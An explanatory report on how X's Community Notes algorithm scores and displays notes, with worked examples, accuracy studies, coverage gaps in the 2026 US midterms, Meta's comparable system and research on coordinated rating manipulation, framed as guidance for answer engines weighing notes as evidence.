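Often several sets of numbers would fit equally well. The algorithm chooses among them by penalising large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), titled after the programme's original name, gives the weights as 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint, as does Laprevotte (November 2026). The algorithm therefore attributes a good rating to shared politics where it can, and the rest to the note's helpfulness.

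Suppose the global average is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient or harsh, and raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. A rating of 1 is then 0.8 above the average, and a rating of 0 is 0.2 below it. The note's helpfulness, *h*, and viewpoint, *v*, have to account for these differences.

If both camps rate the note 1, then *h* + 0.5*v* = 0.8 and *h* − 0.5*v* = 0.8. Both equations hold only if *v* is 0 and *h* is 0.8.

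If the +0.5 camp rates the note 1 and the other camp rates it 0, then *h* + 0.5*v* = 0.8 and *h* − 0.5*v* = −0.2. Adding the two equations gives 2*h* = 0.6, so *h* is 0.3 and *v* is 1.

If only the +0.5 camp has rated the note, the only equation is *h* + 0.5*v* = 0.8, which many pairs of *h* and *v* satisfy. The algorithm picks the pair with the smallest penalty, 5*h*² + *v*². Replacing *v* with 1.6 − 2*h* turns the penalty into 9*h*² − 6.4*h* + 2.56, which is smallest when *h* is 6.4 ÷ 18, or about 0.36.

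| Rating from the +0.5 camp | Rating from the −0.5 camp | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | No |
| 1 | none | 0.36 | 0.89 | No |

In the last case, the note that only one camp had rated fails because of the five-to-one weighting. With equal penalties, it would score 0.64 and pass. More ratings of 1 from the same camp can't raise its score above 0.36, which is the score when the formula fits those ratings perfectly.

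The split note shows how the new formula differs from ordinary voting. If the camp that liked the note were nine times as large as the other, 90% of the ratings would be "helpful", enough to meet the 84% that Twitter's earlier rule required. The new formula would still give the note a score of about 0.3.

These numbers are slightly high. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X's Community Notes team, puts both the global average and the typical rater's leniency at 0.17. With those values, the three scores become 0.66, 0.16 and 0.29, and the same note still passes.

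The example also assumes enough ratings for an exact fit. In practice, the penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The note that everyone likes, whose ratings average 0.8 after the adjustments, would score only 0.25 after four ratings and would need nine to reach 0.40. A note with an adjusted average of 0.5 would need 36.

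A higher score doesn't always mean that more people approved of a note. Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise the score. If the ratings are plotted against the raters' viewpoints and a straight line is fitted through them, the helpfulness term is the line's height at viewpoint zero. When several people near −0.5 like the note and one person at −1 dislikes it, the line slopes upward towards the centre, and its height at zero can rise even though nobody there has rated the note. An answer engine therefore can't assume that a note scoring 0.60 is better established than one scoring 0.45.

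### Checks beyond the formula

A note's viewpoint term must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and both failed notes in the example would fall outside that range. X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the spectrum, and sometimes more.

The second rule matters because a note can fall inside both limits without any ratings from the other side. For example, if only moderates at +0.1 had rated a note, an exact fit would give it a helpfulness of 0.76 and a viewpoint of 0.38.

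Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. If unusually many of them choose a complaint such as missing or unreliable sources, the note needs a score of 0.50 to be shown. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and has several checks for coordinated rating. Once a note is showing, its score may have to fall below 0.39 before it loses that status, so that tiny changes don't repeatedly hide and restore it.

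Since late 2025, X has also run a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has considered them. The 0.40 rule therefore no longer covers every note the public sees, though it is still the best short description of how X selects notes.

### How accurate the notes are

The best-known accuracy study appeared in *JAMA* in 2024. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues collected 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023 and found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination. Reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist assessed a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

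The reviewers judged 97.5% of the 205 notes sampled entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. The partly accurate notes dealt with conclusions that scientists still debate. The reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences.

This is a very good result, but vaccines are a favourable subject. Large studies and official guidance already existed for many of the claims, and a study co-author, Nimit Desai, said the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". About half the notes concerned supposed side effects and 37% concerned conspiracy theories. A contributor writing about an airstrike an hour after it happened has no comparable sources to cite. The study also doesn't report accuracy separately for notes that raters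 rejected, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from the rating system and how much from careful writers.

A later study of health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), had less positive results. It used a system based on language models to re-examine notes that raters had found helpful. The system marked 11.7% as irrelevant and 14.0% as incorrect. Two experts then reviewed 89 notes that the system had marked relevant but incorrect, and found three recurring faults: claims that the sources didn't support, distortions of what a source had found, and conclusions that were too broad.

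The error rates of 14.0% and 0.5% come from studies that applied different tests. Wu and colleagues' system could fail a note because its link didn't support it, even if the note was true. Language models also make mistakes when they judge notes. The share of health notes that would mislead a reader probably lies between the two figures.

The evidence for other subjects is less direct. Wack and Warren's data on the posts people asked Grok about cover every topic, but Grok, rather than an expert, judged whether each post was true. Displayed notes were 4.4 times as common on posts Grok judged false as on those it judged true. If 10% of posts are false to begin with, this likelihood ratio means that a displayed note would raise the probability that a post is false to about 33%.

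Note writers contributed more to this ratio than raters did. Writers added a critical note to 25.4% of the posts Grok classified as false and 10.0% of those it classified as true, a ratio of about 2.5. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones, a ratio of about 1.8.

The real ratio is probably higher than 4.4, because Grok's own errors make the groups look more alike than they are. But an accurate note doesn't always mean the post is false, since some notes only add context. For example, someone may post a real photograph of a flood with the wrong year, and an engine that reads only that the post has a note might conclude that the flood never happened.

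### What the notes cite

Most notes with links cite a single source. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found more than one link in 35.6% of the notes that had any. Social media posts made up 14.0% of the sources, scientific literature 7.0% and encyclopedias 5.8%. A linked social media post can be useful evidence, such as the original version of a doctored video, but it may also be another user's opinion. An engine that counted the note and that opinion as two sources would count the same rumour twice.

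In the *JAMA* sample, 49% of notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids. Some of the notes in this last group must still have been accurate, since only five of the 205 notes in the sample were not fully accurate.

Rating sources across all topics is harder. *Request a Note* (2025) used a list of quality ratings for 11,520 news sites but could match only 20.6% of notes to it. Such lists mostly leave out government pages, company statements and original posts, so a claim about the quality of "the sources in Community Notes" may apply to only about a fifth of notes.

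Community Notes also draw some of their evidence from professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) analysed 664,000 English notes on posts that contributors considered misleading and found that at least 5% linked to a fact-check. The share was 7% among notes with helpful status and 1% among those that raters rejected. An earlier study found 1.2% overall, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checking organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news.

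Contributors rely on fact-checks more for claims tied to a conspiracy theory or broader narrative. In a sample with equal numbers of notes that did and didn't cite fact-checkers, 44% of those that did concerned such claims, compared with 22% of the others. This is probably because these claims take more work to check. One contributor linked to a Wikipedia page to correct a map that supposedly showed California voting Republican in 2020 but actually showed Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984. Another, responding to a claim that Thailand was about to void its vaccine contract with Pfizer, linked to a fact-check for which the Associated Press had asked Thai officials about the claim.

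Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. That is a strong conclusion, given that only 7% of the helpful notes link to professional fact-checks. But counting links understates the influence, because a contributor can learn from a fact-check that a photograph is old and then cite only the original photograph. If fact-checking organisations close, the notes on conspiracy theories will probably suffer first.

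### Why agreement is not the same as truth

The algorithm uses ratings of how helpful a note is, with no separate judgment of whether it is true. These ratings also depend on whether the note is clear and polite. Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, acknowledged that a note with a weak factual basis can appeal to people because it fits what they already assume.

The formula corrects for bias along only one dimension. If the left believes something false and the right doesn't, the right's ratings keep a note that repeats it from being shown. But if both sides believe it, their ratings can meet the formula's requirement for broad agreement. Misreadings of medical studies, like those Wu and colleagues found, can be shown for this reason, because they needn't favour either party.

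Expertise gets no extra weight either. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for ideology. A virologist's rating of a note about vaccines counts no more than anyone else's. The 2022 version dropped raters before the final scoring if their ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. But that filter measures agreement with other raters, so a specialist who is right when most people are wrong would do badly on it.

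The raters may also have more in common than their politics suggests. *Trust the crowd*, a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, cites research showing that the people who take part in fact-checking on X are mostly heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides. Raters who disagree politically may therefore have seen the same mistaken posts.

Contributors can also stop agreeing about a note after it appears. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost helpful status. Notes on health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts. Notes received many new ratings once they were displayed. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author tended to rate it helpful, while those with opposing views tended to rate it unhelpful.

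Some notes were presumably withdrawn because new raters noticed they were wrong, but Chuai and colleagues estimate that polarised rating played a substantial part. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post that claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. The note gained helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to downvote it, and the note lost its status after about a day. Nobody has shown that the appeal caused the loss, but the evidence for the post's claim had not improved.

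X's preview period should now catch some unstable notes before they appear, so the 30.2% may be out of date. But what an answer engine finds can still depend on when it checks. An engine that saved the Kennedy note on the first afternoon would have kept an accurate correction that X no longer showed, while one that checked the next day would have found no note.

### Why it may still be the best available test

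X needs some way to choose among notes, and the alternatives to its algorithm also have serious faults. Twitter compared the algorithm with supermajority voting in a survey experiment in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. Democrats and Republicans also found the algorithm's notes more helpful, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

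Twitter's own staff ran that experiment, which used only 38 notes. In a second round, the effect was 26%. The experiment also measured whether notes persuaded people, which false notes can do. Still, the comparison with voting is fair because both methods chose from the same pool of notes.

Professional fact-checkers are the more obvious alternative, but there are too few to cover the posts that people annotate, and they disagreed with one another on over a third of the posts in Renault and colleagues' first sample. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a review that concluded that small, diverse groups of ordinary people are about as precise as professionals at identifying misinformation. Those results don't fully apply to X, where contributors choose what to rate and can see whose post they are judging.

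X's selection method works best against partisan falsehoods, because a false note is displayed only if it persuades people who would normally be keen to reject it. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted that some good notes would not be shown in order to keep bad ones out. A displayed note is therefore much better evidence than a reply with a thousand likes, which may all have come from one side.

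Most of the faults the algorithm misses come from carelessness. An answer engine is well placed to catch them, because reading the cited source reveals all three faults that Wu and colleagues' experts found. The engine can open the link, check that it supports the note, and cite the source directly. If the link is dead or irrelevant, the engine should go back to treating the note as a tip.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

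Other platforms have copied the idea, including Meta, whose version covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads and also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. As of 9 September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* described the system as fully launched only in the United States, where it has replaced Meta's fact-checking programme. Meta had begun tests in 16 Latin American countries but was not yet publishing notes there.

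Every note on Meta's platforms must include a link to a source. When Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, for a policy opinion, it said contributors can include only one link (*Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025). A contributor's ratings count only after they have rated ten notes. As on X, a note can appear and disappear for two weeks before its status locks. But Meta also lets contributors delete their own published notes, and hides all their notes if they leave the programme.

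TikTok has a version of Community Notes called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested notes under videos. Selvam and colleagues say both use the same general principle as Community Notes, but they know of no published algorithm for either.

Selvam and colleagues count Meta's notes algorithm among those the public can inspect, while Laprevotte calls it closed-source. Both may be partly right, because Meta adopted the code that X had published, but outsiders can't confirm what Meta runs now. Meta lets people browse published notes and says it is still working out how to share more information about the system. Researchers can therefore check whether a note on Facebook is accurate, but not who agreed on it or how narrowly it passed.

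X is far more open, since it publishes both its code and the data behind it. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the data include the notes, the ratings and contributors' enrolment records, and the comment's own analysis would have been impossible without them. An answer engine could use the same files to check whether a note had enough support on both sides and whether its status had changed. But X releases the ratings 48 hours late, partly to stop contributors from copying one another, so an engine can see that X is displaying a note on a post from this morning but can't yet check the ratings behind it.

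## What a missing note tells: the US midterms of 2026

In October 2026 NewsGuard, an American company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts on X that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections. X was showing a Community Note on 13 of them, and the other 93.1% had none. An answer engine that treated a missing note as a sign of accuracy would have accepted nearly all of these false posts.

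### What NewsGuard counted

The figures come from an AFP report published by The Straits Times as *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). AFP gave no method and no sample size beyond "dozens" of posts, but 13 posts make up the remaining 6.9% only if NewsGuard examined 188 or 189. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's election tracker listed 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms. About 210 of those appearances were on X, and the posts NewsGuard examined may be most of them, though neither outlet confirms this.

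The percentage therefore applies to widely shared claims that a watchdog had already chosen to track. One of these claims was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk's account had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims went unflagged. The 13 notes apparently dealt with the other four. Since a note on one copy of a rumour usually applies to the other copies too, an engine could look for notes on any post making the same claim. It would have found one for 15% of the claims, about twice the rate for single posts.

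### Why most notes stay hidden

Low coverage is normal for Community Notes. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. X had shown 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters had rejected 2.8%, and the other 85.2% had no final status. The rate has not improved since, as X published 10.7% of notes in Laprevotte's data for November 2025 to August 2026.

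"Needs More Ratings" can mean that few people rated a note or that many did and disagreed. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes stuck at this status that met the main algorithm's other conditions, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

The notes that do appear are usually late. In early 2025, half appeared within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the post, and half within 4 hours and 47 minutes of the note's submission. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone has written the note, and faster rating can't shorten that part. Laprevotte gives an average delay of 26 hours, which is longer than the median because some notes take days. The delay can be longer in emergencies. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular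 false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found notes on only 10% of them, after 46 hours on average. Professional fact-checkers are no quicker, though, and Laprevotte cites a median of four days for their work on the 2022 midterms.

Some notes also disappear when the post is deleted. By the time Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected their data, 33.4% of posts with a displayed note had been deleted, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes had never been shown. If users deleted midterm posts at similar rates before NewsGuard looked, X had originally put notes on about 8.6% of those posts.

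### The claim that Spencer Pratt got no votes

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. During the following night's count, the Associated Press's automated feed added new votes in two steps. It first added about 24,000 for a group of candidates that included the mayor, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman. A minute later it added the votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, the main conservative challenger. Across both steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). But someone had taken a screenshot between the two steps, and posts on X soon claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes.

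This was easy to check. The county published its results, and fact-checkers explained the mistake. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the records and said, "Each candidate received votes in every update."

DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly disputed the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and X showed none of them. The data were from 10 June, when raters could still have changed whether a note was shown, but DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, confirmed in October that no note had ever passed.

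Raters disagreed on nearly all of the notes, according to NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University tool that distinguishes such notes from those with few ratings. DiResta concludes that when one party's supporters want to believe a claim, their disagreement can block a basic fact-check. We can't tell from a single rumour how often that happens, but another explanation is hard to find here because the evidence was public and clear.

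An answer engine could have gotten this right without a note by finding the county's results or a fact-check on the web, as long as it didn't treat the missing note as a reason to stop looking.

### Why election notes do badly

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the viewpoints that X's algorithm infers from ratings match real politics. They estimated the political positions of X accounts from the members of parliament those accounts follow. They then used each account's position to predict which side the algorithm would place the notes under its posts on. Given one note from each side, they could tell which was which about 81% of the time on average across 13 countries, compared with 50% by guessing. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts were on the other. In Japan and Brazil,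 the division also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

The algorithm thus finds a country's main political division fairly well, and then holds back notes that split raters along it, whether or not they are accurate. Elections bring out this division, and in all four that the researchers examined, X showed a smaller share of the notes about the election than of notes in general.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same weeks |
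|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, which have no party behind them, the share was 39%. (The American 6.9% is a share of proposed notes. It matches NewsGuard's 6.9% of false posts only by coincidence.)

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the hidden notes were accurate, so worse notes could explain part of the gap, since campaigns also attract people who use notes to argue. CCDH (2024), a campaign group against online hate and disinformation, did check accuracy and found that 74% of accurate notes on false claims about the 2024 US election never appeared. The 26% that did appear is well above the 6.9% for American election notes in general, which suggests that raters favour accurate notes, although the two samples are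 hardly comparable.

Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme at X, told Reuters in 2024 that the high bar for showing notes keeps them trusted "across perspectives", the Deccan Herald reported. He said thousands of notes on elections and politics had cleared it that year. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the notes that X shows, but it gives no reason to trust a post without one.

### How much a note, or its absence, is worth

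Suppose an engine is judging an election post and starts from a 50% chance that it is false. NewsGuard's figures suggest that 6.9% of false posts carry a note. The engine also needs the share of true posts that carry one. NewsGuard did not measure that share, so assume for now that it is 0.5%.

Out of 1,000 false posts and 1,000 true ones, 69 false posts and 5 true ones would then have a note. If a post has a note, the chance that it is false is 69 out of 74, or 93%. The other 931 false posts and 995 true ones would have no note, so if a post has no note, the chance that it is false is 931 out of 1,926, or 48%. A missing note therefore lowers the chance by less than two percentage points from the initial 50%.

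The 0.5% is only an assumption, so it is worth trying 2%, and also a lower starting chance.

| Chance that the post is false, before checking | True posts with a note | Chance if there is a note | Chance if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 93.2% | 48.3% |
| 50% | 2% | 77.5% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 27.7% | 9.5% |

The assumption has a large effect on the estimate when a post has a note, but almost none when it doesn't. The best available data, from Wack and Warren's work on posts that people asked Grok about, give a figure closer to 2%. With their shares and even starting odds, a note raises the chance to 81%, and its absence lowers it to 48.6%. Because Grok's errors probably understate a note's value, 93% may not be far off for election claims, but an engine shouldn't rely on it.

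A missing note is even weaker evidence in the first hours after a post appears. At about 15 hours, only half of the notes that will ever be shown are visible. If that holds for both true and false posts, finding no note at that point lowers the chance that a post is false from 50% to about 49.2%. To lower it to 25%, X would have to put notes on about two-thirds of false posts.

An engine should therefore ignore a missing note in its reasoning and not mention it in its answer. "No Community Note disputes this post" would be accurate, but many readers would take it as mild support for the post. A missing note might mean more on a subject such as scams, where raters agree more easily, but nobody has measured what share of scam posts get a note.

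### Meta's notes in the same election

The same calculation isn't possible for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, because Meta publishes only the notes that pass. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 of them from the month before the vote, using the data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. A language model classed 1,669, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of its classifications and agreed with 90% of those. Nobody can work out from these notes how many false posts went without one, or how many accurate notes failed to pass. Laprevotte cites a publication rate of 6% for Meta, lower than X's.

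Some of the notes corrected politicians, which is a limited advance, because Meta used to forbid its professional fact-checkers from flagging politicians' false posts. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. A note on Facebook may therefore not address whether the post is true, so an engine has to read it before counting it as a correction.

### Should an engine read the notes X does not show?

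X includes hidden notes in its public data, so an engine could read them. X has about seven hidden notes for every one it displays, and they exist for hours before any can pass. In the Pratt case, all the notes were hidden.

Wack and Warren's figures imply that 18.4% of the posts Grok judged false had a critical note that X did not display, compared with 8.5% of those it judged true. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of 2.2. If a post is equally likely to be true or false at the outset, a hidden critical note raises the chance that it is false to about 69%. If nobody has written a critical note, hidden or displayed, the chance falls from 50% to about 45%, so the absence of a note is only weak evidence that a post is true.

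However, hidden notes have not passed any test. Eight of the 60 notes on the Pratt claim argued, without proof, that it was true. X's own AI tool for drafting notes at first confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, which seemed to support the rumour. Other notes cited Grok, which had at first described the result as anomalous. An answer engine that counted those notes as human corrections would have been relying on another AI's early guess.

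The number of notes can also be misleading. The 51 accurate notes cited several sources, but these included both the county's results page and a chart made from the county's data, so the notes amounted to far fewer than 51 independent checks.

A wrong note can also do harm without being approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston to 2017. The clip showed a protest in October 2025. X never approved the note, but people shared screenshots in which it looked like an approved correction, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted. An engine that quoted an unapproved note as "a Community Note" would also be presenting a draft as an approved correction.

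An answer engine should treat a hidden note as a tip and follow its link, which in the Pratt case would have led to the county's results. This won't always work. DiResta, who has built a bot that drafts notes on election claims, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. An engine that can't open the source can report that the claim is disputed, but not who is right.

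### Publishing notes by precedent

X could also show more of the notes that are now stuck. In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed doing this by comparing a new note's ratings with those of notes X has already published.

The rule describes each note with eight numbers, four for each of the two camps of raters. They measure how strongly the camp supported the note, how strongly it opposed it, how many of its members rated it and how many of those were far from the centre. A note is published if it meets four conditions:

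1. It does at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X published in the past.
2. No note that raters rejected does at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions after one more rating of the most negative kind.

The subject of the earlier notes doesn't matter, so a note about a ballot count can pass because its ratings were better than those of five notes about, say, fake giveaways.

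Laprevotte ran the rule on 857,256 past notes. It would have published 35,945 that X did not, increasing the number of published notes by 39%. When both published a note, the rule was typically 0.9 hours faster, and 9.3 hours faster on average because it avoided some of X's longest delays. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all of X's published notes. These ratings are opinions about helpfulness, and nobody checked whether the added notes were accurate.

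The rule mainly helps notes that have good ratings but too few of them. The Pratt notes had plenty of ratings, but raters were divided, so the notes would probably have failed the first condition. Even if the rule put notes on 39% more false election posts, raising NewsGuard's figure from 6.9% to 9.6%, a post without a note would still have a nearly 48% chance of being false.

It would also make some manipulation easier. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts working together got 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0% under X's present system. But a single account trying to hide a good note succeeded 5.6% of the time, down from 24.4%. An engine would find more notes but could trust each one a little less.

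## Coordinated rating of Community Notes

In Laprevotte's simulations of X's current scoring, a single account trying to hide a good note succeeded much more often than five accounts trying to get notes published. Hiding is easier because X's formula requires support from both sides. A group can hide an accurate note just by being partisan, but to publish a false one, its accounts have to look like people who normally disagree.

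### When some raters vote against good notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source algorithm on ratings from simulated people. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, which the algorithm had to estimate from the ratings, so they could count its mistakes. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as the ratings on X.

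They measured two error rates in particular:

**suppression rate = helpful notes that the algorithm does not publish ÷ all helpful notes**

**pollution rate = unhelpful notes that it publishes ÷ all notes that it publishes**

A note counts as helpful if its true helpfulness and viewpoint fall within the limits that X applies to its own estimates, so a note just short of the 0.40 threshold counts as unhelpful. Neither rate measures whether notes are true.

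The algorithm did very well in an ideal population, where 2,000 honest, unpolarised raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The suppression rate was 1.3% and the pollution rate 7.0%. But real contributors rate only a tiny fraction of the notes on X. In the larger datasets, where ratings were as sparse as they are on X, honest and unpolarised raters left 30 to 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. Many good notes would therefore stay hidden even without manipulation, probably partly because the formula marks down notes with few ratings.

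The researchers then made some raters dishonest. These "bad raters" acted independently, voting normally on poor notes but tending to rate good notes as unhelpful. When roughly 12% of raters did this consistently, both error rates reached 100%, so no helpful note appeared and every note that did appear was unhelpful. When bad raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have the same effect.

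The pollution rate reached 100% because the helpful notes disappeared, leaving only unhelpful ones. The bad raters never promoted unhelpful notes, and the algorithm published almost the same share of the unhelpful notes as it would have without those raters.

### Why the filter for unreliable raters failed

X's algorithm is supposed to catch bad raters by dropping people who disagree too often with its provisional verdicts. This works while bad raters are a small minority, because honest raters determine the verdicts and the bad ones keep contradicting them. At about 12% of raters, the bad ones can change the verdicts, so someone who rated a good note unhelpful may agree with the verdict while an honest rater who liked the note appears to be wrong.

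Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to this failure, but that can't be the whole explanation. The results were largely the same when they switched the filter off, so the filter apparently did little to protect good notes even before it failed.

In another set of simulations, the bad raters coordinated to attack only good notes with one viewpoint, as a party's supporters might attack notes on their own politicians' posts. When about 20% of raters took part, all the good notes they targeted disappeared, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%. The filter also harmed honest raters, who made up most of those it removed. The share of bad raters needed to hide 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the other raters were and whether they favoured notes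 from one side.

On X, which has about 1.5 million raters, 12% would be 180,000 accounts. Few groups could organise that many, but they may not need to. The simulation chose its bad raters at random, so most were not very active. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of raters on X supply 80% of the ratings, so a much smaller number of very active accounts could presumably supply as many ratings as 180,000 random ones. A group that cares about one politician only needs to make up a large share of the people who rate notes on that politician's posts.

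The 12% figure also depends on how the researchers assumed people behave. They chose settings that reproduced X's mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings, but many other settings would have done so too. Very little can be inferred from the real data about how polarised raters are or how much they differ in leniency, and large differences in leniency alone pushed the suppression rate above 80%. The simulated saboteurs also targeted good notes without error, whereas real ones would sometimes misjudge which notes were good. The researchers ran only one dataset for each combination of settings in this test. The simulation is good evidence that a small minority can break the formula, but not that the breaking point on X is 12%.

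Nudo and colleagues reran X's code without the most active contributors, using real ratings rather than simulated raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) lost their helpful status. The most active tenth of raters were also more polarised than the rest when rating notes on posts by politicians and other partisan accounts.

This shows that a few people can affect thousands of notes, but not that any of them were cheating. Removing ten very active raters also removes many ratings, which lowers notes' scores even if those ratings were ordinary. The researchers did not compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random. They also had to unlock old notes so the algorithm could score them again, whereas X fixes a note's status after two weeks.

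### Accounts that only seem to disagree

To publish a bad note, a group has to overcome the formula's main protection, the requirement for agreement across camps. Selvam and colleagues studied a weakness in this protection. The formula estimates a contributor's viewpoint only from their past ratings, so one person could control several accounts that seem to belong to opposite camps. If those accounts all rate the same note helpful, the formula counts this as agreement between opponents, which the researchers call "synthetic consensus".

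They tested the idea offline, on X's public data up to January 2025, using notes less than two weeks old. They found that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could be pushed over the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. This assumes the accounts could take on any viewpoint found among real raters. With the narrower range the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0%.

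| Notes with a score below | Share movable, narrower range of viewpoints | Share movable, full range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the level for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

A group this small could not publish the worst notes. The notes it could publish already had some support, and many of them may deserve to be shown, because good notes can get stuck for lack of ratings. Nobody checked whether the notes in this test were true, so the share of false notes that a group could publish could be higher or lower than 10.7%.

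The same method works in reverse. The researchers found that many displayed notes would fall below the threshold after a handful of hostile ratings.

Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, and another was an intern there. Those ties could be a reason for distrust if the study had found the system secure, but it reports a serious weakness. The researchers tested only the core formula, and X's additional checks would stop some of these attempts. They also assumed that nobody else would rate the note, but a displayed note attracts new ratings, which could soon get a bad one removed.

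### Five accounts in the British election

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the notes. During the 2024 British general election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative side, including the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Two were active almost exclusively during the election.

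The accounts regularly wrote notes saying "No Note Needed" on the posts they wanted to protect, sometimes in identical words. They also rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful. Across 84 posts, an unusually high proportion of previously visible notes lost their helpful status.

Indicator could not establish who was behind the five accounts. Neither the Conservatives nor Labour answered its questions, and X did not respond. The people running them may have been working for a campaign, or they may have been keen supporters who knew one another. Some of their objections to the notes were reasonable, and some of the notes they attacked survived.

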